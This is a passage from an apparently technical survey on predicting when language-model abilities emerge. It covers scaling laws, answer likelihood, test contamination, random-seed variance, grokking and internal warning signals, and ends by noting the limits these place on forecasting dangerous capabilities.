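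Small models often score at chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, so their accuracy gives developers no information. Developers then rely on the likelihood of the correct answer instead. *Olmo 3* (2025) therefore scored its small experimental models by the negative log-likelihood per byte of reference answers, and used the results to choose training data.

*DataDecide* (2025) tested how well small experiments identify the best training data for a larger model. At most small scales, the probability of the correct option was at least as good a guide as any other score. In the last tenfold increase in compute before the target size, accuracy and the continuous scores that penalise wrong options tended to do better. For early warning, this suggests tracking the probability of the correct answer alone while models are weak, then adding its margin over the wrong answers as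 the models approach success.

### Recognising an answer and producing it

Likelihood measures how readily a model produces an answer, but a model may recognise an answer that it almost never produces. In the Volvo example, Gemma never wrote the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts, and the answer's likelihood was close to zero. When the researchers asked Gemma whether "Volvo Buses" was correct, it gave the token "True" a probability of 0.98. This is weak evidence of knowledge, because the incorrect answer "BMW Group" also got 0.98.

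Gekhman and colleagues therefore also used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations and estimates whether an answer is right. They defined knowledge as the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer scores higher. For the Volvo question, likelihood ranked three of eight pairs correctly, the true-or-false prompt five and the probe all eight. Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe showed on average 40 percent more knowledge than the best score based on output probabilities, though the gap ranged from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. On about 7 percent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

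The low likelihood is accurate in these cases, because the model is very unlikely to write the answer. But a tester could wrongly treat it as a limit on what better elicitation could bring out. Sok and colleagues supplied only the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, while a random first token lowered accuracy. The correct first token reveals part of the answer, so some corrections may reflect the hint rather than stored knowledge.

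The same experiment suggests that the probabilities of individual tokens can help predict which errors a cue will fix. The cue fixed about two-thirds of the errors when the correct first token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but fewer than a third when it had ranked below the top thousand. Near misses can be common. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B ranked the correct answer first on 17.2 percent of questions from one database, but among its top five on 57.9 percent.

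Reasoning before answering also helps models recall facts they cannot state immediately. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could reproduce 95 to 98 percent of a set of facts when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to each one. Without reasoning, they could not reliably answer questions about roughly a quarter to a third of the facts. When models designed to reason did so, they recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Measuring the likelihood of an answer immediately after the question leaves out this part of a model's ability.

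Multiple-choice scores err in the opposite direction, because a model can get credit for picking out an answer it could not have written. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to choose among the options without seeing the question. That model scored 41 percent on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test on which guessing gives 10 percent. A person who asks a model for help with a dangerous task usually has no list of options to offer, so the probability of producing a correct answer is more relevant there than the renormalised probability, even though the renormalised probability is closer to the usual test score.

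### Memorised answers

A model that saw a test during training can give the reference answers a high likelihood without being able to solve the problems. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of competition problems. They fitted scaling laws to the loss on the reference solutions. The estimated floor of the loss fell from 3.59 with no copies to 0.03 with 316. A single copy brought almost every model's loss below the floor estimated for no copies.

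The pass-fail score on the original problems stayed near its baseline up to about ten copies and jumped at about 100, so loss had given an early signal of success on the test. But the signal reflected memorisation, not mathematical skill. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the models solved at most 0.04 percent of them, whatever the number of copies.

Memorisation can also hide progress. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained the models further on separate practice problems. In heavily contaminated models, the loss on the original test solutions rose as memorisation faded. But the same training lowered the loss on altered problems in 14 of 17 conditions.

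In *Hubble* (2025), one copy of a test question in the training data was enough to make models more accurate on some questions, with little or no improvement on unseen questions of the same kind. Testers can check for memorisation by comparing each question with a paraphrase that requires the same skill, as *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) does for accuracy. A model that has the skill should do equally well on both, while one that memorised the question does better on the original. To use this check with likelihoods, a tester would probably have to rewrite the reference solution too, because a memorised solution may become highly probable again once the model has seen its first few words.

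### Tasks with many valid solutions

If a task has a set $A$ of complete correct responses, the chance of success is the sum of their likelihoods:

$$P(\text{success}\mid q)=\sum_{a\in A}P(a\mid q)$$

A model's chance of success is the sum of the probabilities it gives to all correct answers, so the likelihood of one reference solution is a lower bound on that chance. For long answers, this bound is of little use. If a model gives each token of a 100-token solution a probability of 0.9, the likelihood of the whole solution is about 1 in 38,000, even if the model almost always solves the task with different wording.

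The likelihood of the reference solution can even fall as ability grows. Suppose a model solves a problem by the reference method in 10 percent of attempts and by a different method in another 10 percent. Its successor solves it by the reference method in 2 percent of attempts and by the other method in 60 percent. The success rate rises from 20 to 62 percent, while the probability of a solution by the reference method falls from 10 to 2 percent.

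Models also divide probability unevenly among correct answers when they choose from a short list. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested models on lists with two or more correct choices. On average, the most probable correct choice received 55 to 74 percentage points more than the least probable one. Yet the models ranked every correct choice above every wrong one in 52 to 85 percent of the lists. A tester who used the least probable correct choice as the only reference answer would have greatly underestimated the model's ability.

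Chandak and colleagues propose letting the tested model answer freely and asking a second model whether the response means the same as the reference. On difficult MATH problems, a matching model with only 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based check of the answers. This method handles differences in wording, but a correct response that takes a different approach, such as a program with another design, may not match any reference. The matching model also only marks each response right or wrong, so a tester who wants a finer score has to collect many responses to the same question and count the correct ones.

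## Forecasting task success from loss and answer likelihood

Before developers train a large model, their only direct evidence about it comes from smaller models. Scaling laws give them a good estimate of its loss, but Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that improving loss does not show when test scores will rise. Later forecasts also fit a curve that predicts score from loss.

### The two-step method

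Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, forecast the accuracy of two language models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, from a set of much smaller ones. Their first step predicts the loss on a task's correct answers, measured per byte of text, from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

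The first term shrinks as the model grows, the second shrinks as it trains on more text, and $E$ is the limit that the loss approaches as both increase. Compute alone would be a cruder input, because developers can use the same amount to train a large model briefly or a small one for longer, and the two can end up with different losses.

The second step turns loss into accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

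$$\text{Acc}(L)=b+\frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}}$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss at the middle of the curve and $k$ sets how steep it is. The constant $a$ is negative, so accuracy rises as loss falls. At high loss, accuracy approaches $a+b$, which should be near the level of guessing. At low loss, it approaches $b$, which is close to 100 percent.

To fit both formulas, the team trained a "ladder" of 16 small models with the same architecture and data mix as the two targets. They used four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and trained each on four amounts of text. For the first formula, they used each model's loss at the end of training, averaged over its last five checkpoints (copies saved during training) to reduce noise. For the second, they used about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy, one from each checkpoint. For each task, they chose the constants that minimised the squared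 difference between predicted and actual accuracy. They also added an artificial point at zero loss and 100 percent accuracy, since small models may never get near the top of the curve.

The whole ladder took about 1 percent of the compute used for the two target models together, or 3.2 percent of the compute for the smaller one alone.

### A worked extrapolation

For HellaSwag, the test of plausible continuations, the fitted loss formula is

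$$L=\frac{11.23}{N^{0.20}}+\frac{60.37}{D^{0.26}}+0.50$$

The smaller target has 6.89 billion parameters and trained on 3.95 trillion tokens. The three terms are then 0.121, 0.032 and 0.50, which gives a predicted loss of 0.653. The fitted sigmoid turns this into accuracy:

$$\text{Acc}=0.99-\frac{0.73}{1+e^{-12.74\,(0.653-0.77)}}\approx 0.86$$

The model's actual accuracy was about 82 percent, and the team's own forecast missed it by 1.2 points. The error here is larger because the published constants are rounded. An exponent printed as 0.20 could be anything from 0.195 to 0.205, and that range alone shifts the predicted accuracy from 83 to 87 percent.

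Rounding matters this much because the curve is steep. The table applies the same sigmoid to a hypothetical prediction that is 0.03 below the model's actual loss, an error of roughly 3 to 5 percent.

| Actual loss | Actual accuracy | Predicted accuracy | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 27.1% | 27.6% | 0.5 |
| 0.90 | 37.7% | 42.0% | 4.3 |
| 0.78 | 60.2% | 67.1% | 6.9 |
| 0.65 | 86.0% | 89.6% | 3.6 |

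The same error in predicted loss throws off the forecast of task success by about 14 times as many points near the steep middle of the curve as it does where the model performs near chance. This makes early warning difficult, because an ability goes from rare to reliable in that steep part.

Two other tasks show the effect of steepness. On CommonsenseQA, whose sigmoid is shallow, the predicted loss for the smaller target was off by 11.7 percent, but the predicted accuracy was off by only 3.1 points. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, a 7 percent error in loss contributed to a 10.4-point error in accuracy.

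### How accurate the ladder was

The average error across all eight tasks was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. On four tasks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, the forecasts for both models came within about two points. Bhagia and colleagues had excluded two other tasks beforehand because their loss and accuracy were too noisy. Errors in predicted accuracy tended to be larger on tasks where the largest ladder model's loss fluctuated more between its last checkpoints, with a correlation of 0.82. Developers can measure this fluctuation before training the large model, so they can tell in advance which forecasts are likely to be less accurate.

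When the team cut the ladder's compute to 0.1 percent of the smaller target model's, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3 percent to about 12 percent.

They also tried a loss that takes the wrong options into account, since accuracy depends on those too. This loss predicted accuracy better when they knew its true value, but its values fell in a very narrow range. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options, a loss of 0.69 corresponded to guessing and 0.65 to 83 percent accuracy. Small errors in predicting the loss therefore led to large errors in predicting accuracy.

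In all these forecasts, the model's answer is the option with the lowest loss. Forecasting was much harder when the prompt listed the options and the model had to give the letter of the right one. Models generally guess on tests in this format until they have several billion parameters, so the ladder models provided no useful data. In both target models, lettered accuracy stayed at chance early in training, rose rapidly at about the same moment on every task, and then grew steadily, and no sigmoid fitted the whole curve. The team did forecast the final MMLU scores to within half a point, but only with checkpoints from the target models themselves, taken up to a quarter of the way through training for one and halfway for the other. Changing the answer format therefore removed much of the lead time, although the questions were the same.

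Other developers have used the same two steps. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an earlier forecast for ARC Challenge, in which Meta's researchers related compute to the likelihood of the correct answer, then used a sigmoid to relate that likelihood to accuracy. They included Llama 2 models in the second step to cover higher compute. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a predicted average of 38.4 percent on 22 tasks, against an observed 38.7. That forecast used separate curves for 17 of the tasks and scaled up the result. An average like this can be accurate even if the forecasts for individual tasks are not, because their errors can cancel out.

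### GPT-4's coding forecast

The best-known forecast of this kind skipped the intermediate loss. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a prediction of GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The fitted relation was

$$-\,\text{average of }\log(\text{pass rate})=\alpha\,C^{-k}$$

where $C$ is compute, $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants, and the pass rate is a model's chance of solving a given problem in one attempt. The logarithm brings out progress at low success rates.

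The logarithm also makes the formula unusable for a problem that a model has never solved, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore restricted the fit to problems that every model in it had solved at least once, given many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training finished. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one graphed in the report. According to OpenAI, the predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

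The result is good evidence that rare successes can become predictably more frequent over a thousandfold increase in compute, but it provides no evidence about the hardest problems, which most resemble a capability that has not yet appeared. The GPT-4 Technical Report also states that some capabilities remain hard to predict. On Hindsight Neglect, a task that Google DeepMind researchers later listed as an example of a sudden jump, accuracy had been falling as models grew until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

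### How often a simple trend exists

A forecasting method that succeeds on a few chosen tasks may not work on most tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. They found a close fit to a linear law on 18 of them, or 39 percent. Under such a law, accuracy forms a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the model's loss on general text, such as the exponential of that loss.

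They sorted the other 28 tasks by the shape of the curve:

- **Inverse:** performance gets worse as loss improves.
- **Nonmonotonic:** performance changes direction, for example rising and then falling.
- **Noisy:** performance improves overall, but with large fluctuations.
- **Trendless:** performance has no clear relation to loss.
- **Breakthrough:** performance stays flat and then rises steeply, like a sigmoid.

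The paper gives no numerical cutoff for these categories, so another researcher might classify borderline tasks differently.

Two-step forecasts use a curve instead of a straight line and often use the loss on the task's own answers, so the 39 percent is not their success rate. A sigmoid can describe a breakthrough task once part of the rise is visible, but before then many different sigmoids fit the same flat line. In the ladder experiments, the choice of loss mattered less than one might expect. For the smaller target, loss on general web text gave an average error of 2.0 points, and loss on the correct answers gave 3.8. Web-text loss did far better on two science tests but worse on MMLU and HellaSwag, which had the most questions.

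Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that a trend can depend on how researchers set up the experiment. They compared two research groups' results on ten shared tasks. CommonsenseQA had a nonmonotonic curve in one group's results and a clean scaling law in the other's, though the groups' setups differed in several ways, including the number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared trendless in one group's results because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, which of two training datasets looked better depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or computer code.

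Performance on some tasks may not improve with scale. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, made two-step forecasts of how well models can imitate people's survey answers and their choices in psychology experiments. Across 85 small models, loss fell regularly with compute in every area they studied. They then used 35 larger models to relate loss to accuracy, and concluded that accuracy on most tasks would improve with scale. But larger models were no better at reproducing some human tendencies, such as risk aversion, and further training on the tasks did not change that.

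### Using more than an average loss

Two research groups tried in 2026 to improve these forecasts with information that an average loss leaves out.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had models process solutions written by an expert, which can be a person or a stronger model. At each token they recorded statistics such as the rank of the expert's token among the model's predictions, whether it was in the top five, and how uncertain the model was. Combining ten statistics with eight ways of weighting the tokens gave 80 candidate measures. To choose one for each task without hindsight, they fitted curves to the first half of the early checkpoints and kept the measure that extrapolated best to the second half.

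They then tested how well this measure, general loss and compute each predicted accuracy over an 18-fold increase in compute. The data came from a single training run of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. They fitted each curve on checkpoints up to step 80,000 and compared its prediction with the actual accuracy at step 1.4 million on ten multiple-choice tasks. The table gives the errors in percentage points for four of the tasks and the average over all ten.

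| Task | Chosen measure | General loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of ten tasks | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The new measures more than halved the average error but were the best predictor on only five of the ten tasks. The paper calls their errors on the other five comparable to the best alternative's, which is hard to accept for ARC Easy and OpenBookQA. Some of the near-zero errors are probably luck, because the results come from one training run and one final checkpoint. Patel and colleagues did not forecast accuracy, but they showed that the measures follow smooth curves on harder reasoning tests over a fourfold increase in compute.

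Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced the fitted formula with a small neural network. They trained it on records of 144 training runs, each including accuracy on 66 tasks. For a new run, the network uses the accuracies from the first 20 percent of training and the probabilities the model assigns to 256,000 individual tokens of general text to predict accuracy for the rest of the run.

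The network's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for sigmoids fitted to average loss, even though the researchers gave the sigmoids the true future loss instead of a prediction. The network also produces ranges meant to contain the actual accuracy 80 percent of the time, and they did so 77.6 percent of the time.

About 90 percent of the improvement came from the flexible model and the history of accuracies, and only about 10 percent from the losses on individual tokens. This limits the method's value as an early warning, because a history of accuracies contains little information when every score so far is at chance. The forecast also reaches at most five times the compute already used. Hu and colleagues tested the method only on classification tasks.

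### Holding the training data fixed

Loss is a much better guide to ability when the models being compared learned from the same data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs on the Line* that the pretraining data (the text used in a model's main phase of training) determines how a model's loss on one body of text relates to its loss on other texts and tasks. Model size, tokenizer and even large differences in architecture generally had little effect on this relationship.

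In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) assume, in line with this finding, that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities. In their small-scale check of this assumption, two variants of the usual language-model architecture followed the same curve from loss to accuracy on several easy tasks. If the assumption holds, a small model trained for a long time and a larger one trained briefly can supply points on the same curve, as in the ladder method.

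Under this assumption, models with equal loss have equal ability, but this does not show how low the loss must be for a model to succeed. According to the paper, abilities can be hard to know in advance, and the correspondence between loss and ability breaks when the data changes. This limits comparisons between different companies' models, or between generations trained on different data.

The loss forecast also has statistical limits. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They could see no law when they tried only four combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each size, and they needed 256 to estimate one accurately. Separate estimates from 128 training runs each agreed near the data but still gave widely different values for the floor of the loss, which matters more the further a forecast extends.

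Training after pretraining adds another source of error. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that methods such as teaching a model to follow instructions can shift its scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute. A curve fitted to models before this stage may therefore underestimate the finished model's scores. This later training may also follow predictable patterns. *Universal scaling law* (2026) cites sigmoid curves relating training scale to accuracy for both pretraining and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs.

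### Fine-tuning models that still score at chance

Most of these methods need small models that already do better than chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied the harder case in which every available model still performs at chance. They found that models fine-tuned on the task, meaning trained further on examples of it, began to succeed at a higher loss than models given only a few examples in the prompt. The more examples they used for fine-tuning, the higher the loss at which success began.

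They describe a task score as flat until the pretraining loss $L$ falls below some value $L_*$, after which the score rises in a straight line:

$$\text{score}=B+A\,\max(L_*-L,\;0)$$

The value of $L_*$ depends on the number of fine-tuning examples $m$:

$$L_*(m)=c+k\,(\log m)^{\alpha}$$

The other letters are constants. The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model on different numbers of examples and fitted both formulas together. They then reduced $m$ to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict when a model would begin to succeed without fine-tuning. They tested this prediction on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters from the same family.

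The predictions succeeded on all four tasks: MMLU, grade-school mathematics, CommonsenseQA and a test of whether sentences are grammatical. To find out how early they could have made each prediction, the researchers repeated the fit without the most capable checkpoints. The first models to succeed had used 4.3 times as much compute as the best model in the fit on MMLU, 3.9 times as much on mathematics, 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA and 2.3 times on grammar.

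They counted a prediction as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true value of $L_*$, measured in loss per token. That can be a wide margin for large models. They also predicted when Llama 2 models would begin to solve APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16 percent of them. They predicted that success would begin at a loss about 0.15 lower than that model's, which they estimated would require about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this forecast because no Llama 2 model of that size existed.

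Snell and colleagues acknowledge that their fourfold lead is far smaller than the thousandfold extrapolation for GPT-4. But the GPT-4 forecast started from problems that smaller models could sometimes solve, while theirs started from models with almost no success. They also caution that fine-tuning may help less on tasks that combine many skills, such as agent tasks.

### Forecasts for dangerous capabilities

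In the forecasts that worked, the smaller models already had some success or began to succeed after fine-tuning. The larger model was trained on similar data with similar methods, and the test kept the same format throughout and had enough questions to keep noise low.

Tests of dangerous capabilities often fail to meet these conditions. For example, earlier models had no successes on AISI's cyber range Cooling Tower, so a tester had no successes to fit a curve to. An attack can also take many valid routes, so the loss on any one reference answer is a poor predictor of success. Fine-tuning might make successes appear earlier, but it would mean training a model to carry out attacks, which is itself risky.

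These forecasts covered exam questions, commonsense tests, school mathematics, short programs and simulated human behaviour, but none was for a dangerous capability. Ziems and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Held and colleagues on how behaviours related to AI risk change with scale, but a tendency to behave a certain way is different from the ability to complete a harmful task. In 2023, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training large models, and hoped this would become a common goal. A prediction registered while every available model still fails a dangerous-capability test would be much stronger evidence than a curve fitted after one has passed.

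## Jumps that smooth measures do not anticipate

Forecasts based on loss or answer likelihood rely on a score continuing to follow the curve fitted to earlier models. Some jumps depart from that curve, and changing the scoring rule does not remove them. A score can stay at chance until training loss falls below a threshold. Two training runs that differ only in random details can end with very different abilities. A network may form the mechanism it needs late in training, after a long period without visible progress. Developers can also change a model after pretraining, through reinforcement learning or better elicitation (the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and compute used to bring out an ability), so that it succeeds at tasks it had always failed.

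### Flat scores above a loss threshold

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text and tested their checkpoints on twelve datasets. On eight of these, scores improved from the start. The other four were the MMLU exam questions, a Chinese exam set called C-Eval, and grade-school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. On these, all three models stayed at chance until their training loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed.

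The researchers then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the average probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The average probability also began to improve only at the loss threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but it was no better than random guessing until the loss reached that threshold.

A Brier score can improve this much without the model learning anything about the questions. Each question has four options, and each letter is correct equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on A scores zero on a quarter of the questions and two on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each letter 0.25 scores 0.75, half as high (lower is better). Neither model uses the question, and both give the correct option an average probability of 0.25.

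Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as progress. They apply the same standard to the 2023 paper that argued sudden abilities are an artifact of the metric, and conclude that only the largest model beat chance on the four tasks that paper rescored with the Brier score. Their conclusion depends on a guess about how the 2023 paper scaled its scores.

One objection is that a flat stretch followed by a bend may still be continuous. Du and colleagues describe the score, with guessing set to zero, as

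$$\text{score}(L)=\begin{cases}f(L) & \text{if } L<\eta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $L$ is the training loss, $\eta$ is the threshold and $f$ rises as the loss falls. If $f$ starts from zero at the threshold, as $\eta-L$ does, the score never jumps and only its slope changes. Their curves fit this description, since scores climbed gradually once the loss passed 2.2. A bend leaves more time to react than a jump, because frequent testing can catch the start of the climb. But the flat stretch before it contains no information about where the bend will come.

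The stretch may not be perfectly flat either. With MMLU's 14,042 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 25 percent is about 0.4 percentage points, so a true rise of half a point would be hard to detect. The answer format may also explain part of the plateau, because small models often guess when they must answer with a letter, as in the forecasts of Bhagia and colleagues. Du and colleagues scored the mathematics problems only by exact match, so those two thresholds could be artifacts of that scoring.

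The value of 2.2 is no use as a general warning level, because losses are not comparable between models trained on different text.

### Chance differences between training runs

A random seed is a number that determines a model's initial parameters and the order of its training examples. Researchers usually train one model at each size, so they can't tell the effect of size from the effect of the seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* separated the two by training hundreds of small models at each size, identical except for the seed.

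In the main experiment, 200 models of each size learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. The smallest models all failed. At many larger sizes, the results formed two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low. As the models became wider or deeper, more of them landed in the high cluster. A curve that followed one random seed across sizes could therefore rise gradually, or it could jump if the model at one size fell in the low cluster and the model at the next size fell in the high one.

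Exact-match accuracy might have created these clusters by turning small differences into success or failure. To check, the researchers used a continuous error score based on the worst token in each answer:

$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max_i\,\ell_i(x)$$

Here $X$ is the set of test problems and $\ell_i(x)$ is the loss on token $i$ of the correct answer to problem $x$. One bad token is enough to fail an exact-match test, and this score also depends on the worst token. But it has no cutoff, so a small change in the model's probabilities changes the error only slightly. The two clusters remained under this score.

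The experiments also showed a real minimum size. On a counting task with 250 seeds per size, no single-layer model, however wide, could count beyond the lengths it had trained on. On addition, successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Above that minimum, the probability of success grew gradually, and most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes.

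The same pattern appeared in a pretrained language model. The researchers replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random values 80 times and continued training each copy on a mix of news and MMLU questions. With 5 percent MMLU data, most copies scored near zero because they did not give valid answers. With 10 percent, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20 percent, every copy scored around 25 percent or higher. At 10 percent MMLU data, the copies' losses on the answers also formed more than one cluster, while the distribution of their training losses had a single smooth peak. This experiment is weaker evidence about knowledge than about format, since the main split was between copies that could produce a valid answer and copies that could not.

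A grammar experiment avoids that problem. Small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both of two rules: move the main auxiliary verb, which is correct English, or move the first one. The test used sentences for which the rules produce different questions, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Models with three layers scored around 70 percent. Most models with six layers scored 100 percent, but some scored zero because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

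### How averages across runs mislead

If a share $p$ of runs succeeds, the average score is

$$\text{average}=p\,s+(1-p)\,f$$

where $s$ is the mean score of successful runs and $f$ the mean score of failed ones. Suppose successful runs score 90 percent and failed runs score zero.

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| Medium | 30% | 27% | 0% |
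| Large | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| Very large | 90% | 81% | 90% |

No model scores near 54 percent, even though the average suggests that ability grows steadily and that a large model is about half competent. A researcher who trained one model at each size would most likely see a jump between medium and large, and might wrongly conclude that the task requires a large model.

Averaging across runs can also create a decline. In the counting experiments, average accuracy fell and then recovered as models became wider. Successful runs improved throughout, but the average fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded.

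The most useful quantity for early warning is the probability that a training run produces the ability, because it can rise while most runs still fail. Estimating it requires many runs. If 5 percent of runs at some size would succeed, a single run has a 95 percent chance of failing, and ten runs have a 60 percent chance of all failing. Training a frontier model even ten times would be extremely expensive. Resetting a few layers, as in the Qwen experiment, is cheaper, but it measures how easily a model relearns an ability rather than how likely it was to learn it originally.

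### Mechanisms that form late in training

Seeds also affect when an ability appears within a single training run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models with saved checkpoints. They used five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned it. At the smaller sizes, some runs never did, and the rest learned it at widely different times.

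The probability of the correct token, a continuous metric, stayed very small and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Checkpoints were usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the rise may have been gradual within that interval. The time of the jump varied slightly between prompts, so the researchers used single prompts, and an average over many would look smoother.

To find the cause, they examined attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a network uses for its next prediction. Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it recovered most of the missing performance. Much of what the model needed was therefore already in place before its answers improved.

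Sparse parity is a simple task in which partial learning earns no credit. The input is a string of ones and zeros, and the answer depends on whether a few hidden positions contain an odd or even number of ones. If there are three such positions and a network has found two, the third still reverses the answer half the time, so the network's guesses on random inputs are no better than chance. No metric based on its answers would reveal the progress.

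Baherwani and colleagues tested a version in which the network had to predict 16 output bits, each determined by three of 16 input bits, with 560 possible combinations of three positions. Loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped sharply as the network learned the right positions for one more output. In the drop they examined closely, two attention heads shifted to the correct positions at the same time. When the researchers biased the heads towards the correct positions from the start, the network learned smoothly and almost immediately, which showed that finding the positions had taken nearly all the training time.

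In sparse parity, training loss is flat during the plateau, whereas in grokking the delay begins after training loss has fallen. Van Duijn and colleagues describe grokking as a network first memorising a small set of examples and then, after much more training, suddenly finding a solution that works on new ones. The classic task is modular addition, such as finding the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by 97. Test accuracy can stay low for thousands of steps after the network has fitted every training example.

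Internal measures can change during this delay. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) tracked a measure of curvature in the training process that rose before test accuracy did. At the lowest learning rate, it rose with 95 percent of the time to grokking still remaining, compared with 24 percent at a learning rate 100 times higher. Language models may have similar delays. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) reports delayed learning of grammar in models with 35 to 130 million parameters, but the internal changes accompanied the improvement, which does not show that they could have predicted it.

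### Why internal warnings depend on knowing the mechanism

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) provides the most direct test of an internal warning. It followed 30 small models with the same settings but different random seeds as they learned induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. Earlier research had established that induction depends on an attention head that looks at the immediately preceding token, and Howe used the formation of this head as the warning.

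The alarm came a median of 975 steps before induction appeared, or about 15 percent of the training up to that point. Its timing predicted the order in which models acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The best training-loss threshold, chosen in hindsight, had the same correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps. Small early improvements in copying did not predict when induction appeared, with a correlation of −0.03.

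The alarm was less reliable when the training data changed. Howe built an artificial language in which attention to the previous token was useful for reasons other than induction, then trained ten models that could not learn induction, and the alarm went off in all ten. The false alarms disappeared when the alarm also required an early improvement in copying. In models that did learn induction, this combined signal came a median of 1,900 steps in advance.

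Choosing to track attention to the previous token required knowing that induction depends on it. For parity, measuring how close a network is to the right positions likewise requires knowing those positions. In separate grokking experiments, Howe also tried a general measure that required no such knowledge. It seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in a follow-up test it also gave warnings in runs that could not acquire the ability. It had largely been detecting the researchers' changes to the training.

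Such jumps seriously limit the use of smooth measures for predicting dangerous capabilities. Induction is a simple ability with a well-understood mechanism, but no one has a comparable account of how a model plans a long attack on a computer network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues that if an ability can appear after a small increase in training, tests of intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model.

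### Reinforcement learning from no observed success

Reinforcement learning can produce a jump without further pretraining. In a common method, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. If every attempt fails and the reward is pass-fail, all rewards are zero and the model has nothing to learn from.

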